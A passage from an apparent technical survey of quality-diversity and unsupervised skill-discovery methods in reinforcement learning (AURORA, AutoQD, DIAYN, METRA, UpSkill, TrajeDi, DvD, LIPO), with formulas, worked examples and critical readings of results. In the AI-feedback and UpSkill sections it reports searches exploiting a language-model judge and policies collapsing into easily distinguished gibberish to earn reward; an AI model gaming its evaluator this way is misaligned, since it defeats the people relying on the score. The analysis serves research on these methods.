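Despite this, AURORA covered nearly as many end positions as a search that used the end position as its descriptor. It also found variety that this hand-written descriptor left out. In an air-hockey task, a robot arm pushed a puck, and AURORA received the puck's whole path. Its archive contained more varied paths for a given end position than the archive built with the hand-written descriptor. In some runs, the six-legged robot learned to roll onto its back. When the code had only two numbers, the robot's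 orientations became less varied, but its end positions remained about as varied as before.

People still chose the camera and when to take the picture. A picture taken after three seconds of walking shows where the robot is and how it is standing, but not how it got there. Two gaits that end in the same place and pose therefore get the same descriptor, however good the autoencoder is.

Grillotti and colleagues applied the idea to a physical four-legged robot, which learned for five hours without a simulator. Their method, URSA, reduced joint angles and body height to two numbers. In simulation, its gaits covered about four times as much of the range of joint angles as those of two competing methods, although one of these learned a single gait and the other only eight. After damage, URSA did best in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones. The researchers chose the inputs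 here too, and they also defined which postures were safe. The robot had to stay upright, so a gait like the elbow walk would have counted as unsafe.

### AutoQD: comparing how policies spend their time

An autoencoder's code is good for rebuilding pictures or joint angles, which is only indirectly related to telling policies apart. *AutoQD* starts from a direct description of behaviour, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action:

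ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The state-action occupancy ρ(s, a) is the state occupancy with actions included. Dividing it by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a there, so the occupancy determines how the policy acts in the states it visits, but not how it would act elsewhere. The 10¹⁸ maze policies that follow route A all have the same occupancy, and so would two policies with different goals that happened to act alike.

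AutoQD measures the difference between two occupancies with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. This is the distance between the averages of certain features φ under each distribution:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖E_P[φ] − E_Q[φ]‖

The exact version needs infinitely many features, so AutoQD approximates it with D random ones:

φᵢ(s, a) = √(2/D) · cos(wᵢ · [s; a] + bᵢ)

where [s; a] is the state and action written as one list of numbers, and the program draws the weights wᵢ and the shift bᵢ at random. The cosines pick up differences that a plain average misses. Suppose one policy holds a joint at angle 0, and another switches it between −1 and +1. The average angle is 0 for both. But the average of cos(2 × angle) is 1 for the first policy and about −0.42 for the second. With enough random cosines, two different distributions are very unlikely to agree on all of them.

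The rest of the method turns these averages into an archive:

1. Run each policy five times and average its features over time, which gives 100 numbers per policy.
2. Find the four directions in which these lists vary most across the archive, giving more weight to policies with higher returns. This is a weighted form of principal component analysis (PCA).
3. Rescale each direction so that the middle 90% of policies lie between −1 and 1, and cut it into ten intervals, which gives about 10,000 cells.
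4. Fill the cells with CMA-MAE for 500 rounds, repeating steps 2 and 3 after rounds 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300.

*AutoQD* proves that distances between the long lists approach the true MMD as the numbers of runs and features grow. The proof doesn't cover the reduction to four numbers, which can place very different policies close together.

The experiments used six simulated bodies and three seeds per method. The table compares AutoQD with searches that used the same optimiser but different descriptors. The hand-written descriptor was foot contact, except for Swimmer, where it measured how the body bends and how straight it travels. Each entry gives the QD-score in tens of thousands, followed by the Vendi Score. To compute the QD-score, the researchers re-sorted every method's policies into an archive using the hand-written descriptor.

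| Body | AutoQD | Hand-written | AURORA | AURORA with whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4; 72.4 | 182.6; 39.5 | 5.6; 1.1 | 19.2; 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8; 5.3 | 24.9; 3.4 | 11.4; 5.8 | 11.4; 4.8 |
| Hopper | 1.8; 4.5 | 1.2; 2.9 | 1.1; 2.7 | 1.4; 2.1 |
| Swimmer | 21.3; 16.9 | 11.1; 4.7 | 8.1; 6.8 | 10.3; 7.2 |
| Walker2d | 18.4; 8.4 | 11.4; 10.2 | 7.7; 2.5 | 13.0; 4.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1; 12.2 | 1.8; 1.6 | 3.0; 2.9 | 3.4; 3.4 |

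AutoQD had the highest QD-score on every body, even though the hand-written descriptor defines that score. Two other baselines, limited to ten behaviours each, scored lower than AutoQD on both measures throughout. The Vendi Scores are somewhat biased towards AutoQD, because the researchers calculated them from a separate set of the same kind of random features that AutoQD uses.

The QD-scores are more surprising, and the descriptor may not fully explain them. On BipedalWalker, the original search with hand-written descriptors never learned to walk properly. Its best return was about 7, compared with 239 for AutoQD. The researchers also ran PGA-MAP-Elites, which uses gradients, with the hand-written descriptors. On HalfCheetah, it filled 368 cells of the hand-written archive, compared with 238 for AutoQD and 94 for the original search, and its policies had much higher returns. It also filled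 the most cells on Walker2d. On Ant, however, it filled 185 cells, compared with 2,046 for AutoQD. A descriptor's results therefore depend heavily on the optimiser used with it, and the table doesn't establish that learned descriptors are better in general.

### Asking a judge what looks different

Another way to get a descriptor is to ask people. It is hard to list every way two gaits can differ, but easier to watch three gaits and say which of the last two is more like the first. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, train a descriptor on such answers. If the judge says that policy 1 is more like policy 2 than policy 3, the loss is

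L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three descriptors, D is the distance between two of them, and m is a margin. With m = 1 and distances of 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5. Training pulls policies 1 and 2 together and pushes 1 and 3 apart until the second distance exceeds the first by at least 1. The method, QDHF, collects new judgements as the search goes on, because answers about random early policies say little about the better ones that follow.

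In the two robot experiments, a program answered in place of human judges by comparing the true positions of an arm's tip or of a robot in a maze. The experiments can therefore test how well QDHF recovers a known measure. The table gives coverage in percent, first for every solution a search found and then for those left in its final archive.

| Descriptor | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
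|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| QDHF | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| AURORA (best variant for each column) | 63.2 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 23.7 |

QDHF encountered nearly as much variety as the search that knew the true positions, but in the maze it then discarded almost half of that variety because the policies were too similar under its learned measure. Anyone using a learned descriptor to enumerate strategies should therefore keep every policy the search evaluates, if storage allows, and sort them again later under other descriptors.

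Only the third task, generating images, used judgements from real people, and it did so through a model trained on them. In a blind comparison, people judged QDHF's images more diverse than a standard generator's in 67% of answers, and less diverse in 25%. People can disagree about what is similar. A judge who watches the legs will call the swinging-arm and tightrope gaits alike, and a descriptor trained on that judge's answers will group them together. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), which trains a descriptor on similar questions, leaves the problem of differing judges to future work.

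A language model can also measure how solutions differ. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) does this for stories, opinions and poems. The user names an axis, such as romance to horror, and the model's probability for each label places a text along it. In a blind test, people and the model agreed on a text's category 83% of the time, compared with 80% between two people.

But the user still has to name the axis. A search for stories between romance and horror doesn't also vary the narration between first and third person. When the axis was whether the hero was the spy or the politician, many stories neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which any writer given that premise would care about. The search also seems to have exploited the model that judged the stories. Above a quality score of 0.995 out of 1, the model's ratings agreed less well with people's, and the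 researchers suspect that some texts contained phrasings that the model rated highly but human readers didn't like. A control policy could exploit a video-judging model in the same way, by moving oddly enough to get a new label without doing anything usefully different.

### Rare differences and visual noise

Learned descriptors reveal behaviour that nobody specified, such as the robots on their backs. They are less certain to reveal the differences that matter, because autoencoders and PCA both favour whatever varies most in the data.

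Suppose an archive holds 1,000 gaits. Stride length is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is about 0.083. Ten gaits raise an arm, which counts as 1, and the rest count as 0. The variance of this feature is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, an eighth as much. If four unrelated features vary more than the arm does, a PCA that keeps four components leaves the arm out. The search then compares an arm-raising gait with ordinary gaits that have the same stride, and discards it if its return is lower. The PCA is next retrained on fewer than ten arm-raising gaits, which makes it even less likely to include the arm.

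Ding and colleagues also object that AURORA and similar methods capture the variety in current solutions, which may not be the variety that leads to better ones. AutoQD's results on Walker2d seem to be an example. Its policies varied mostly in how they used their lowest joints, and none of those the researchers inspected walked with large steps that coordinated the upper and lower joints. On HalfCheetah, many policies slid along close to the ground. The researchers suspect that the search found these stable movements early and that four numbers could then capture little except variations on them. Giving more weight to successful policies could make this worse, but on Walker2d removing the weights made no significant difference over eight seeds.

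A longer descriptor would leave room for more differences, but it also multiplies the cells, which is why, as Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out, methods compress behaviour in the first place. The alternative is to tell the search what matters. RUDA, Grillotti and Cully's extension of AURORA, keeps a list of policies that have proved useful for a chosen task. It multiplies a new policy's distances by

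relevance = 1 / (average distance to the nearest useful policies)

A policy 0.5 away from the useful ones has its distances doubled, so it enters the archive more easily, while one 4 away has them cut to a quarter. This concentrates the archive's limited space near the policies already found useful, but makes the archive sparser in regions that nobody has yet found a use for, where an unforeseen strategy might be.

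Large differences unrelated to the policy cause the opposite problem. For example, a lamp in AURORA's maze might switch on at random and brighten the whole picture. The autoencoder could remove an error from all 12,288 values by recording the lamp's state in one number, so training would strongly favor doing so. Two runs of the same policy, with the lamp on and off, would then get very different descriptors, and the archive could store near-identical copies as if they were new strategies. Independent noise in every pixel should do less harm, since no short code can reproduce it.

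Grillotti and Cully did not test distractions of this kind. The closest evidence comes from a version of AURORA that was more likely to mutate policies whose images the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. On the six-legged robot, this version's coverage fell after 5,000 iterations, and they suspect that outliers had filled the archive and spoiled the autoencoder's training.

One way to detect such noise is to run the same policy repeatedly and measure how much its descriptor changes. *AutoQD* reports this test for up to 400 policies, with 32 runs each. On most bodies, AutoQD's descriptors varied far less between runs than AURORA's or the hand-written ones, often by orders of magnitude. But low variance shows only that a descriptor is repeatable, and one that left out the arms entirely could still pass the test.

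## Skill discovery: rewarding behaviour that reveals which skill is running

The methods so far measure how each policy behaves and compare the measurements. Skill discovery instead trains a policy network alongside a second network, the discriminator. The policy receives an extra input z, say a number from 1 to 4, which stays the same for a whole episode. The discriminator estimates z from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward replaces the task's own and increases with the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct z, so the policy has to learn to behave differently for each value. Each value then selects a skill.

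### Mutual information and the DIAYN reward

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy measures the uncertainty:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Four equally likely skills have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty about the skill that remains after seeing a state, the mutual information is

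I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

It is zero when all the skills visit the same states equally often, and 1.39 when every state gives the skill away.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, turned this quantity into a reward that an ordinary algorithm can maximise. Their method, DIAYN, starts from the fact that I(S; Z) is the average of log p(z|s) − log p(z). Calculating p(z|s), the true probability of the skill given the state, would mean adding up everything the agent might do under every skill. DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate q(z|s) instead, which gives

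r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

The average of this reward never exceeds the true mutual information, so training pushes up a lower bound.

Suppose skill 3 of four is running and the discriminator gives it a probability of 0.9. The reward is log 0.9 − log 0.25 = −0.11 + 1.39 = 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. If the discriminator gives all four skills 0.25, the reward is zero. If it gives skill 3 only 0.05, the reward is −1.61. Without the constant term log p(z), the reward could never rise above zero, and the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as it could.

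Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw z at random, with the same chance for every skill.
2. Run an episode with that z and calculate r at every step.
3. Update the policy to increase r, plus a small bonus for acting randomly.
4. Update the discriminator to predict z better from the states.

The bonus helps spread the skills out, because a skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will sometimes enter them, and the discriminator will then mistake one skill for the other. Skills can still share states early on if that leads to higher rewards later. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway, and DIAYN learned skills that all went down the hallway and separated in the room beyond.

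*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) had already used this reward, calculating the same difference of logarithms once per episode, from the final state. Its 30 skills learned to finish in different places on a grid where random pushes disturbed a fifth of the moves. Its general algorithm also learns p(z), choosing skills more often if they already earn a high reward. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with 50 skills, the effective number in use fell about tenfold because the others were hardly ever trained, so DIAYN keeps the probabilities equal.

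DIAYN found alternative solutions to the underpowered-car task, where several skills got out of the valley without receiving the task's reward. Most began by backing up to gain speed, while others went forwards, then backwards, then forwards again. The simulated cheetah learned to run in both directions at various speeds, to flip and to fall over, but none of its skills could imitate a demonstration of a handstand. The four-legged Ant learned to walk along many curves but never in a straight line. On the usual reward for running forwards, none of its skills scored above 1,000, roughly what an Ant gets for doing nothing. Someone using these skills as a list of what the Ant can do would have missed the standard solution to this task. One remedy is to give the skill reward only to policies that already do the task well.

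### State occupancies form a polytope

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many of the possible policies a method like this can find. They describe a policy by its state occupancy ρ(s), which is AutoQD's ρ(s, a) summed over actions. ρ(s) has one number per state, and these sum to 1. If the reward depends only on the state, the return is proportional to Σ ρ(s) r(s).

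Any mixture of two achievable occupancies is also achievable, because the agent can toss a weighted coin before each episode to decide which policy to follow. The achievable occupancies therefore form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and no dents. Each corner, or vertex, is the occupancy of at least one deterministic policy.

In an invented world of three rooms, the polytope is a triangle with these vertices:

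| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| V | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| W | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

U is the best policy if only room 1 gives reward, V if only room 2 does, and W if only room 3 does. If rooms 1 and 2 give equal reward, U, V and every mixture of them tie at 0.9. In general, every reward has an optimal policy at some vertex, and every vertex is optimal for some reward. But a vertex is usually optimal for many rewards, so knowing that a policy is at a particular vertex does not identify the reward it was trained on.

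Eysenbach and colleagues define the vertex discovery problem as finding the smallest set of policies with at least one at every vertex. No other formal problem in this literature comes as close to complete enumeration. A solution would contain an optimal policy for every reward that depends on the state, without duplicates. In the maze, the set would need only one of the 10¹⁸ policies that follow route A. It would still be far larger than a list of ways to reach the exit, because it would also include the best policies for rewards nobody cares about, such as a reward for standing in a particular dead end.

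### Why mutual information leaves vertices out

The same paper writes the mutual information as an average distance:

I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) · D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄)

where ρ_z is the occupancy of skill z and ρ̄ is the average occupancy of all the skills. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far one distribution is from another. Maximising the sum puts all the probability on policies that are as far as possible from the average.

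In the three rooms, using U and V half the time each gives an average occupancy of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). U and V are each 0.31 nats away from this average, so the mutual information is 0.31. W is only 0.04 nats away. Using all three equally often would lower the mutual information to 0.22, so maximising it leaves W out, even though W is the only optimal skill when room 3 is rewarded. Allowing a third value of z would not help, because the extra skill would just copy U or V.

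The argument also limits the number of skills in larger worlds. At the optimum, every skill in use is equally far from the average. With n states, the average has n − 1 free numbers, and the shared distance is one more unknown. Each distinct skill adds one equation, so n skills determine all n unknowns. There are therefore at most n distinct skills, unless a further skill's distance happens to equal the shared one. A world with ten states and four actions can have up to 4¹⁰ vertices, or about a million, and maximising mutual information would select at most ten of them.

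Two obvious fixes also fail. When the discriminator received actions as well as states, the method found three of six vertices in one example, no more than before. Training a separate policy for every combination of state and action missed the best policy for a reward that was equal in two states. Eysenbach and colleagues know of no practical algorithm that solves the problem exactly.

What mutual information does find is a good place to start learning. The average occupancy of the skills is the point from which the farthest achievable policy is as near as possible, much as a town might place a fire station. In the three rooms, no policy is more than 0.31 nats from it. The paper proves that this starting point minimises, for the worst possible reward,

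regret + D(ρ* ‖ ρ̄)

where ρ* is the occupancy the agent moves to once it learns the reward, and regret is the reward it still misses. This helps an agent prepare for an unknown task, but the proof assumes that the agent can move directly from one occupancy to another. A real agent can only change its weights and see where it ends up. The analysis also treats the skills as free to use completely different parameters, whereas in practice they share one network that may be unable to represent some of the vertices.

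### Small movements and the reply from distance

Even a perfect optimiser would leave out vertices. A more immediate problem in practice is that mutual information depends on whether states can be told apart, not on how far apart they are. For example, a robot could learn to stand still with its knee at four slightly different angles, or to run north, south, east and west. If the discriminator assigns 99% probability to the correct skill in both cases, both sets of four skills earn 1.38 nats. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the original paper and used the bonus for random actions to address it.

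According to *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), the discriminator's reward penalises the agent for reaching new states, because the discriminator hasn't yet learned which skill leads there. In the example with four skills, moving from a familiar state to a new one could cut the reward from 1.28 to zero.

METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, proposed, rewards distance instead. It measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. A network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, under the constraint that one step can change the list by a length of at most 1. The skill z is now a direction, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is

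r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over an episode these rewards add up to (φ(end) − φ(start)) · z, the net distance travelled in direction z. If a robot can get from one knee angle to another in three steps, that change can earn at most 3, while reaching a place 200 steps away can earn up to 200. METRA also works from camera images, where a distance between raw pixels would mean little. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated bodies and tasks, and it was the only one that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from images alone.

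However, this measure can miss strategies that someone listing them would want to find. For the Ant, φ had two numbers, which captured running in every direction but not necessarily different leg positions. A robot can switch between stepping and hopping within a few time steps, so two gaits that lead to the same place are close together by this measure, and METRA's objective gives little reward for learning both. Park and colleagues prove that a simplified version of METRA amounts to PCA with distances counted in time steps. It can therefore leave out a rare raised arm, as AutoQD's PCA could.

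Whether METRA departs from mutual information is disputed. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) note that it enforces its constraint only on average. In a trained Ant, the squared length of a step in φ averaged 0.988, but individual steps varied widely, so the limit of 3 for the knee isn't guaranteed. They also show that METRA trains φ on something very close to a lower bound on mutual information, and that its reward drops the part of the bound that discourages exploration. Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), builds on this analysis and roughly matched METRA on six tasks. When they restored the missing part, so that the reward was for mutual information alone, CSF failed to discover skills. Both papers therefore agree that, in practice, mutual information needs something extra to make the agent travel.

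*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces SD3, which adds that push without measuring distance. SD3 estimates how often each skill visits each state. It rewards a skill for visiting states that the other skills seldom visit, with a bonus for states that the skill itself has rarely visited. In a maze with ten skills, DIAYN's paths were easy to tell apart but never reached the far side. SD3's paths reached it, but not when the researchers removed the bonus.

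They also trained each method without a task reward and then briefly trained it on each of 12 robot tasks. SD3 reached 77% of an expert's score, compared with 61% for METRA and 75% for each of two other recent methods. These scores measure how quickly a skill adapts to a new task. A method could score well with only a few useful skills, so the scores are weak evidence about how many strategies it finds.

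### UpSkill: strategies for a language model

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, adapted CSF to language models that solve mathematics problems. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the skill is a number from 1 to 5 in front of the question, as in "Strategy 3". An answer earns reward for being correct and for being typical of its strategy. The second part is

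Σₜ log [ p(yₜ | z) / average over all five strategies of p(yₜ | z′) ]

where yₜ is the token at position t, and every probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.6 under the current strategy and 0.1 under each of the other four. The average is 0.2, so the token adds log 3, or 1.10 nats.

This sum can overstate the mutual information. With five strategies, the mutual information between the strategy and the whole answer is at most log 5, or 1.61 nats, but the reward averaged about 8 in one successful run. The formula weights all five strategies equally at every token, even when earlier tokens have already revealed which one is running. An answer can therefore keep earning reward for small differences in wording long after its strategy is obvious.

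The clearest results come from a small puzzle in which a tiny network sees three digits and has to combine two of them with an arithmetic operation to make the third. Trained only to be correct, the network succeeded 79.3% of the time, and five attempts did no better than one because all five were the same. With UpSkill, different strategies specialised in different operations. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 89.7% of puzzles, but a single attempt succeeded only 39.0% of the time. A simpler method worked better, which was to start from an equally capable network and train it for correctness alone, with a small penalty for drifting away from the starting network. At least one of five attempts then succeeded on 94.0% of puzzles, and a single attempt succeeded on 90.8%.

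The main experiment used 2,000 training problems and 500 test problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For each kind of training, the table shows the run that did best with five attempts. Each entry gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, followed by the percentage solved in at least one of five.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | UpSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
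| Qwen 2.5-7B | 53.4; 86.0 | 58.5; 89.8 | 64.7; 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 77.0; 90.4 | 84.2; 93.2 | 78.0; 94.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.2; 70.4 | 36.2; 75.6 | 20.4; 60.6 |

Shah and colleagues report that Qwen gained 3.4 points with five attempts, averaged over several runs. Comparing the best runs gives gains of 3.2 points for Qwen and 0.8 points (four problems out of 500) for Llama. They also say that UpSkill preserves accuracy on a single attempt. This is true for Llama compared with the untrained model, but UpSkill raised that accuracy by only one point, while ordinary training for correctness raised it by seven. The smallest model got worse on both measures. These figures also exclude runs in which training collapsed, often because each strategy had turned into its own kind of gibberish, which earns a high reward because it is easy to tell apart.

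Qwen improved from 86.0% to 91.2% with five attempts after training that rewarded only the differences between strategies and never indicated which answers were correct. It also improved with a single attempt, from 53.4% to 61.6%, so the gain did not come only from trying five different strategies.

The strategies themselves are less impressive. In one Llama model, strategy 1 was chaotic and self-referential, strategy 3 began by repeating the problem, strategy 4 was long-winded, and strategies 2 and 5 were much alike. One Qwen model had strategies that answered in Spanish, in Chinese and in programming syntax. Shah and colleagues prove that more mutual information guarantees a larger gain from several attempts, but only if strategies that produce more different text also differ more in how often they succeed. That condition may fail when strategies differ only in language, because translating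 a calculation into Spanish changes nearly every word but may not change the success rate.

In another example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. One strategy calculates 400 ÷ 4 and 400 ÷ 2 and subtracts. Another names the unknown amounts D and R, then does the same arithmetic. Training with ten or twenty strategies instead of five did not increase the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. The researchers suggest that many of these problems can be solved in only one or two broad ways.

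## Rewarding a population for producing different trajectories

DIAYN's discriminator receives one state at a time, so it can fail to detect differences in the order of events. For example, suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and nothing else to observe. One policy alternates between the buttons, starting with either at random. Another picks a button at random and presses it for the whole episode. At every step each policy has a 50% chance of pressing A, so the two have the same state occupancy and the same state-action occupancy. But in an episode of ten presses they never produce the same sequence.

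Both policies need a memory of what they have already done. Memory matters most in games where each player sees only part of the situation, because the meaning of a move can depend on everything that came before it. For this reason Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare whole trajectories, where a trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Their method, TrajeDi, trains n policies together and rewards them for having different distributions over trajectories. It measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

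JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ|πᵢ) · log [ P(τ|πᵢ) / P̄(τ) ]

where P(τ|πᵢ) is the probability that policy i produces τ, and P̄ is the average of the n distributions. This is the mutual information between a trajectory and the policy that produced it, so its maximum is log n, or 0.69 nats for two policies.

For a single agent, the objective would be the policies' total return plus α times this divergence, where α is a weight. Lupu and colleagues designed TrajeDi for zero-shot coordination, in which two players agree on a training method, train separately, and then have to cooperate without practice. They therefore add one more policy, the best response (BR), which learns to work with every member of the population. Training maximises

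Σᵢ [ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) + J(BR, πᵢ) ] + J(BR, BR) + α · JSD

where J(π, μ) is the return when π and μ play together. Self-play is the return a policy gets with the partner it trained with, and cross-play is the return with a partner from a separate run.

### One action can be enough

Suppose two policies control a humanoid for 100 steps and walk identically. At step 50, the first wiggles a finger with 99% probability and the second with 1%. Their divergence is 0.64, or 92% of the maximum. A pair that differed this much at all 100 steps would score 0.69, so learning a different walk would barely increase the divergence.

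Long episodes make this worse, because small differences accumulate. If one policy chooses left 55% of the time and the other 45%, the divergence is 0.005 after one such choice and almost 0.69 after 1,000. The objective has then saturated, so it no longer rewards the policies for moving further apart.

TrajeDi's remedy is a discount that limits how far each difference counts. For every step t, it computes a version of the trajectory's probability in which actions further from t carry less weight:

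δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = Πₜ′ πᵢ(aₜ′|sₜ′)^(γ^|t−t′|)

The discounted divergence JSD_γ replaces the logarithm in the original formula with log(δᵢ,ₜ/δ̄ₜ), averaged over all the steps, where δ̄ₜ is the average of δᵢ,ₜ over the policies. This γ is separate from the discount on rewards. At γ = 1 every action counts fully at every step, which gives the original divergence. At γ = 0 only the action at step t counts. For the two pairs above, the scores are:

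| γ | Pair that differs at one step | Pair that differs at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

With a lower γ, a single finger wiggle adds little to the score. But a policy that wiggles its finger throughout the episode still scores as fully different, because the formula doesn't account for whether an action matters to the task. The discount also works only if the policies are somewhat random. If the first policy always wiggled its finger at step 50 and the second never did, the pair would score 0.69 at any γ above zero, since a probability of zero stays zero when raised to a positive power.

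### A matrix game and Hanabi

Lupu and colleagues first tested TrajeDi on a game in which one player picks one of ten rows, the other picks one of ten columns, and both receive the reward listed for that combination. Ten combinations give a reward of 1. Eight of them, such as row 3 with column 3, share no row or column with another of the ten. The other two are rows 1 and 2 with column 1. Some neighbouring combinations give 0.02, and the rest give nothing.

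Only the pair that shares a column can satisfy the whole objective. If one policy played row 3 with column 3 and another played row 7 with column 7, no best response could match both. Without the diversity term, the population and its best response could all converge on row 5 with column 5, while a separate run converged elsewhere.

The experiment compared 50 TrajeDi populations of two policies each, 50 populations without the diversity term, and 50 individual agents. All learned to get the full return in self-play. In cross-play, the best responses to the TrajeDi populations also got the full return, while the other two groups did only slightly better than chance. TrajeDi worked well for coordination here but poorly for enumeration, because the game has ten optimal solutions and a population of two that maximises the objective always contains the same two.

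A fuller version of the work, by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), applied TrajeDi to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They have a limited supply of hints about colour or rank, and the highest score is 25. The agents used Other-Play, a method that prevents them from relying on arbitrary labels, such as treating red differently from blue. On a poster about this work, Lupu and colleagues give these scores:

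| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Other-Play agents | 24.24 | 23.65 |
| Best response to a population of them | 24.17 | 23.66 |
| The same, with TrajeDi | 24.22 | 24.09 |

Training with a population made no difference until the diversity term was added, and adding it closed most of the gap between self-play and cross-play. The size of the benefit depends on the implementation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reran both methods. TrajeDi scored 15.95 in cross-play with populations of five and Other-Play scored 14.94, a difference well within the uncertainty of 2.47 on TrajeDi's score.

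High cross-play is also weak evidence that a search has found many strategies, because separate runs can achieve it by all learning the same strategy. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary PPO on Hanabi with an unusually large bonus for random actions. After training, they made each policy always take its most probable action. Policies from independent seeds then worked together almost perfectly and beat earlier specialised methods in cross-play, without any population or diversity term.

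### Diversity via Determinants: volume instead of distance

Clustering is another way for a population to earn a high diversity score without much variety. If the reward is the average distance between policies, half the population can gather at one extreme and half at the other. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by rewarding the volume that the population spans. Their method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD), describes each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states. The similarity of policies i and j is

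Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖² / 2ℓ²)

where φᵢ is the list of policy i's actions and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. DvD maximises the total return plus λ times the determinant of the matrix K. For two policies the determinant is 1 − K₁₂², which is 0 if they act identically and close to 1 if they act very differently. In a population of any size, two identical policies give the matrix two identical rows, so the determinant is zero however far apart the others are.

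Parker-Holder and colleagues illustrate this with a small task that has exactly five optimal policies. Each is a pair of moves: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1). These are the four corners of a square and its centre. The distances between all pairs of policies add up to about 19.3. Replacing the centre with a second copy of a corner raises the sum to about 20.5, so a search that rewarded total distance would favour the duplicate. The same replacement lowers the determinant to zero. Among populations of five optimal policies, only the one containing all five has a positive determinant.

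They also prove that if a finite task has at least M distinct optimal policies, then for some value of λ, a population of M policies is optimal only if it consists of M different optimal policies. The proof counts two policies as different if they act differently in any state. In the maze, M policies that all follow route A would therefore qualify, as long as they differed in squares they never enter. DvD prevents exact duplicates but, like TrajeDi, doesn't identify which actions matter.

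The closest test of enumeration used the simulated Cheetah and Ant with rewards for running either forwards or backwards. In the median of ten seeds, populations of three learned both directions on both bodies. In a different task, a point had to get round a wall by first moving in a way that lowered its reward. DvD solved this with all ten seeds, while ordinary evolution strategies and a method that rewards average distance got stuck at the wall. The distance-based method also failed to train on four standard tasks, sometimes because it replaced good behaviour with novel behaviour. DvD lost little performance on those tasks, partly because it switches λ between 0 and 0.5 during training, depending on which value has recently improved the return.

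On the humanoid, five DvD agents trained with gradients reached a median best return of 6,091 over seven seeds. Five agents trained without the diversity term reached 5,654, and a single agent reached 5,727. Standing still earns about 5,000, so all three methods learned to do more than stand. These returns show that diversity helped exploration, but they don't measure how many ways of running the five agents found.

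### Calling policies different when they fail together

In cooperative games, pairing policies with partners can show which differences between the policies matter. Forkel and colleagues give a game with three actions in which two players earn 2 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and −2 if one chooses 1 and the other 2. If either chooses action 3, they earn 1. "Always 1" and "always 2" are equally good conventions, but a player following one and a player following the other earn −2 together. A humanoid that starts wiggling a finger can still work with the same partners, so it doesn't count as a new solution.

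Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, turn this into an objective. In their method, LIPO, each policy maximises

J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − α · max_{j≠i} J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

plus a term that encourages variation within each policy. In the three-action game with α = 0.5, a second policy that copied "always 1" would score 2 − 1 = 1, while one that chose "always 2" would score 2 + 1 = 3.

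*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) shows the advantage of cross-play over comparing actions with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Two teams can divide the work identically but walk different routes round the kitchen. A comparison of their actions would treat the teams as entirely different, although the cooks could swap partners without losing any return. Cross-play measures the return after such a swap, so it counts the two teams as using one convention.

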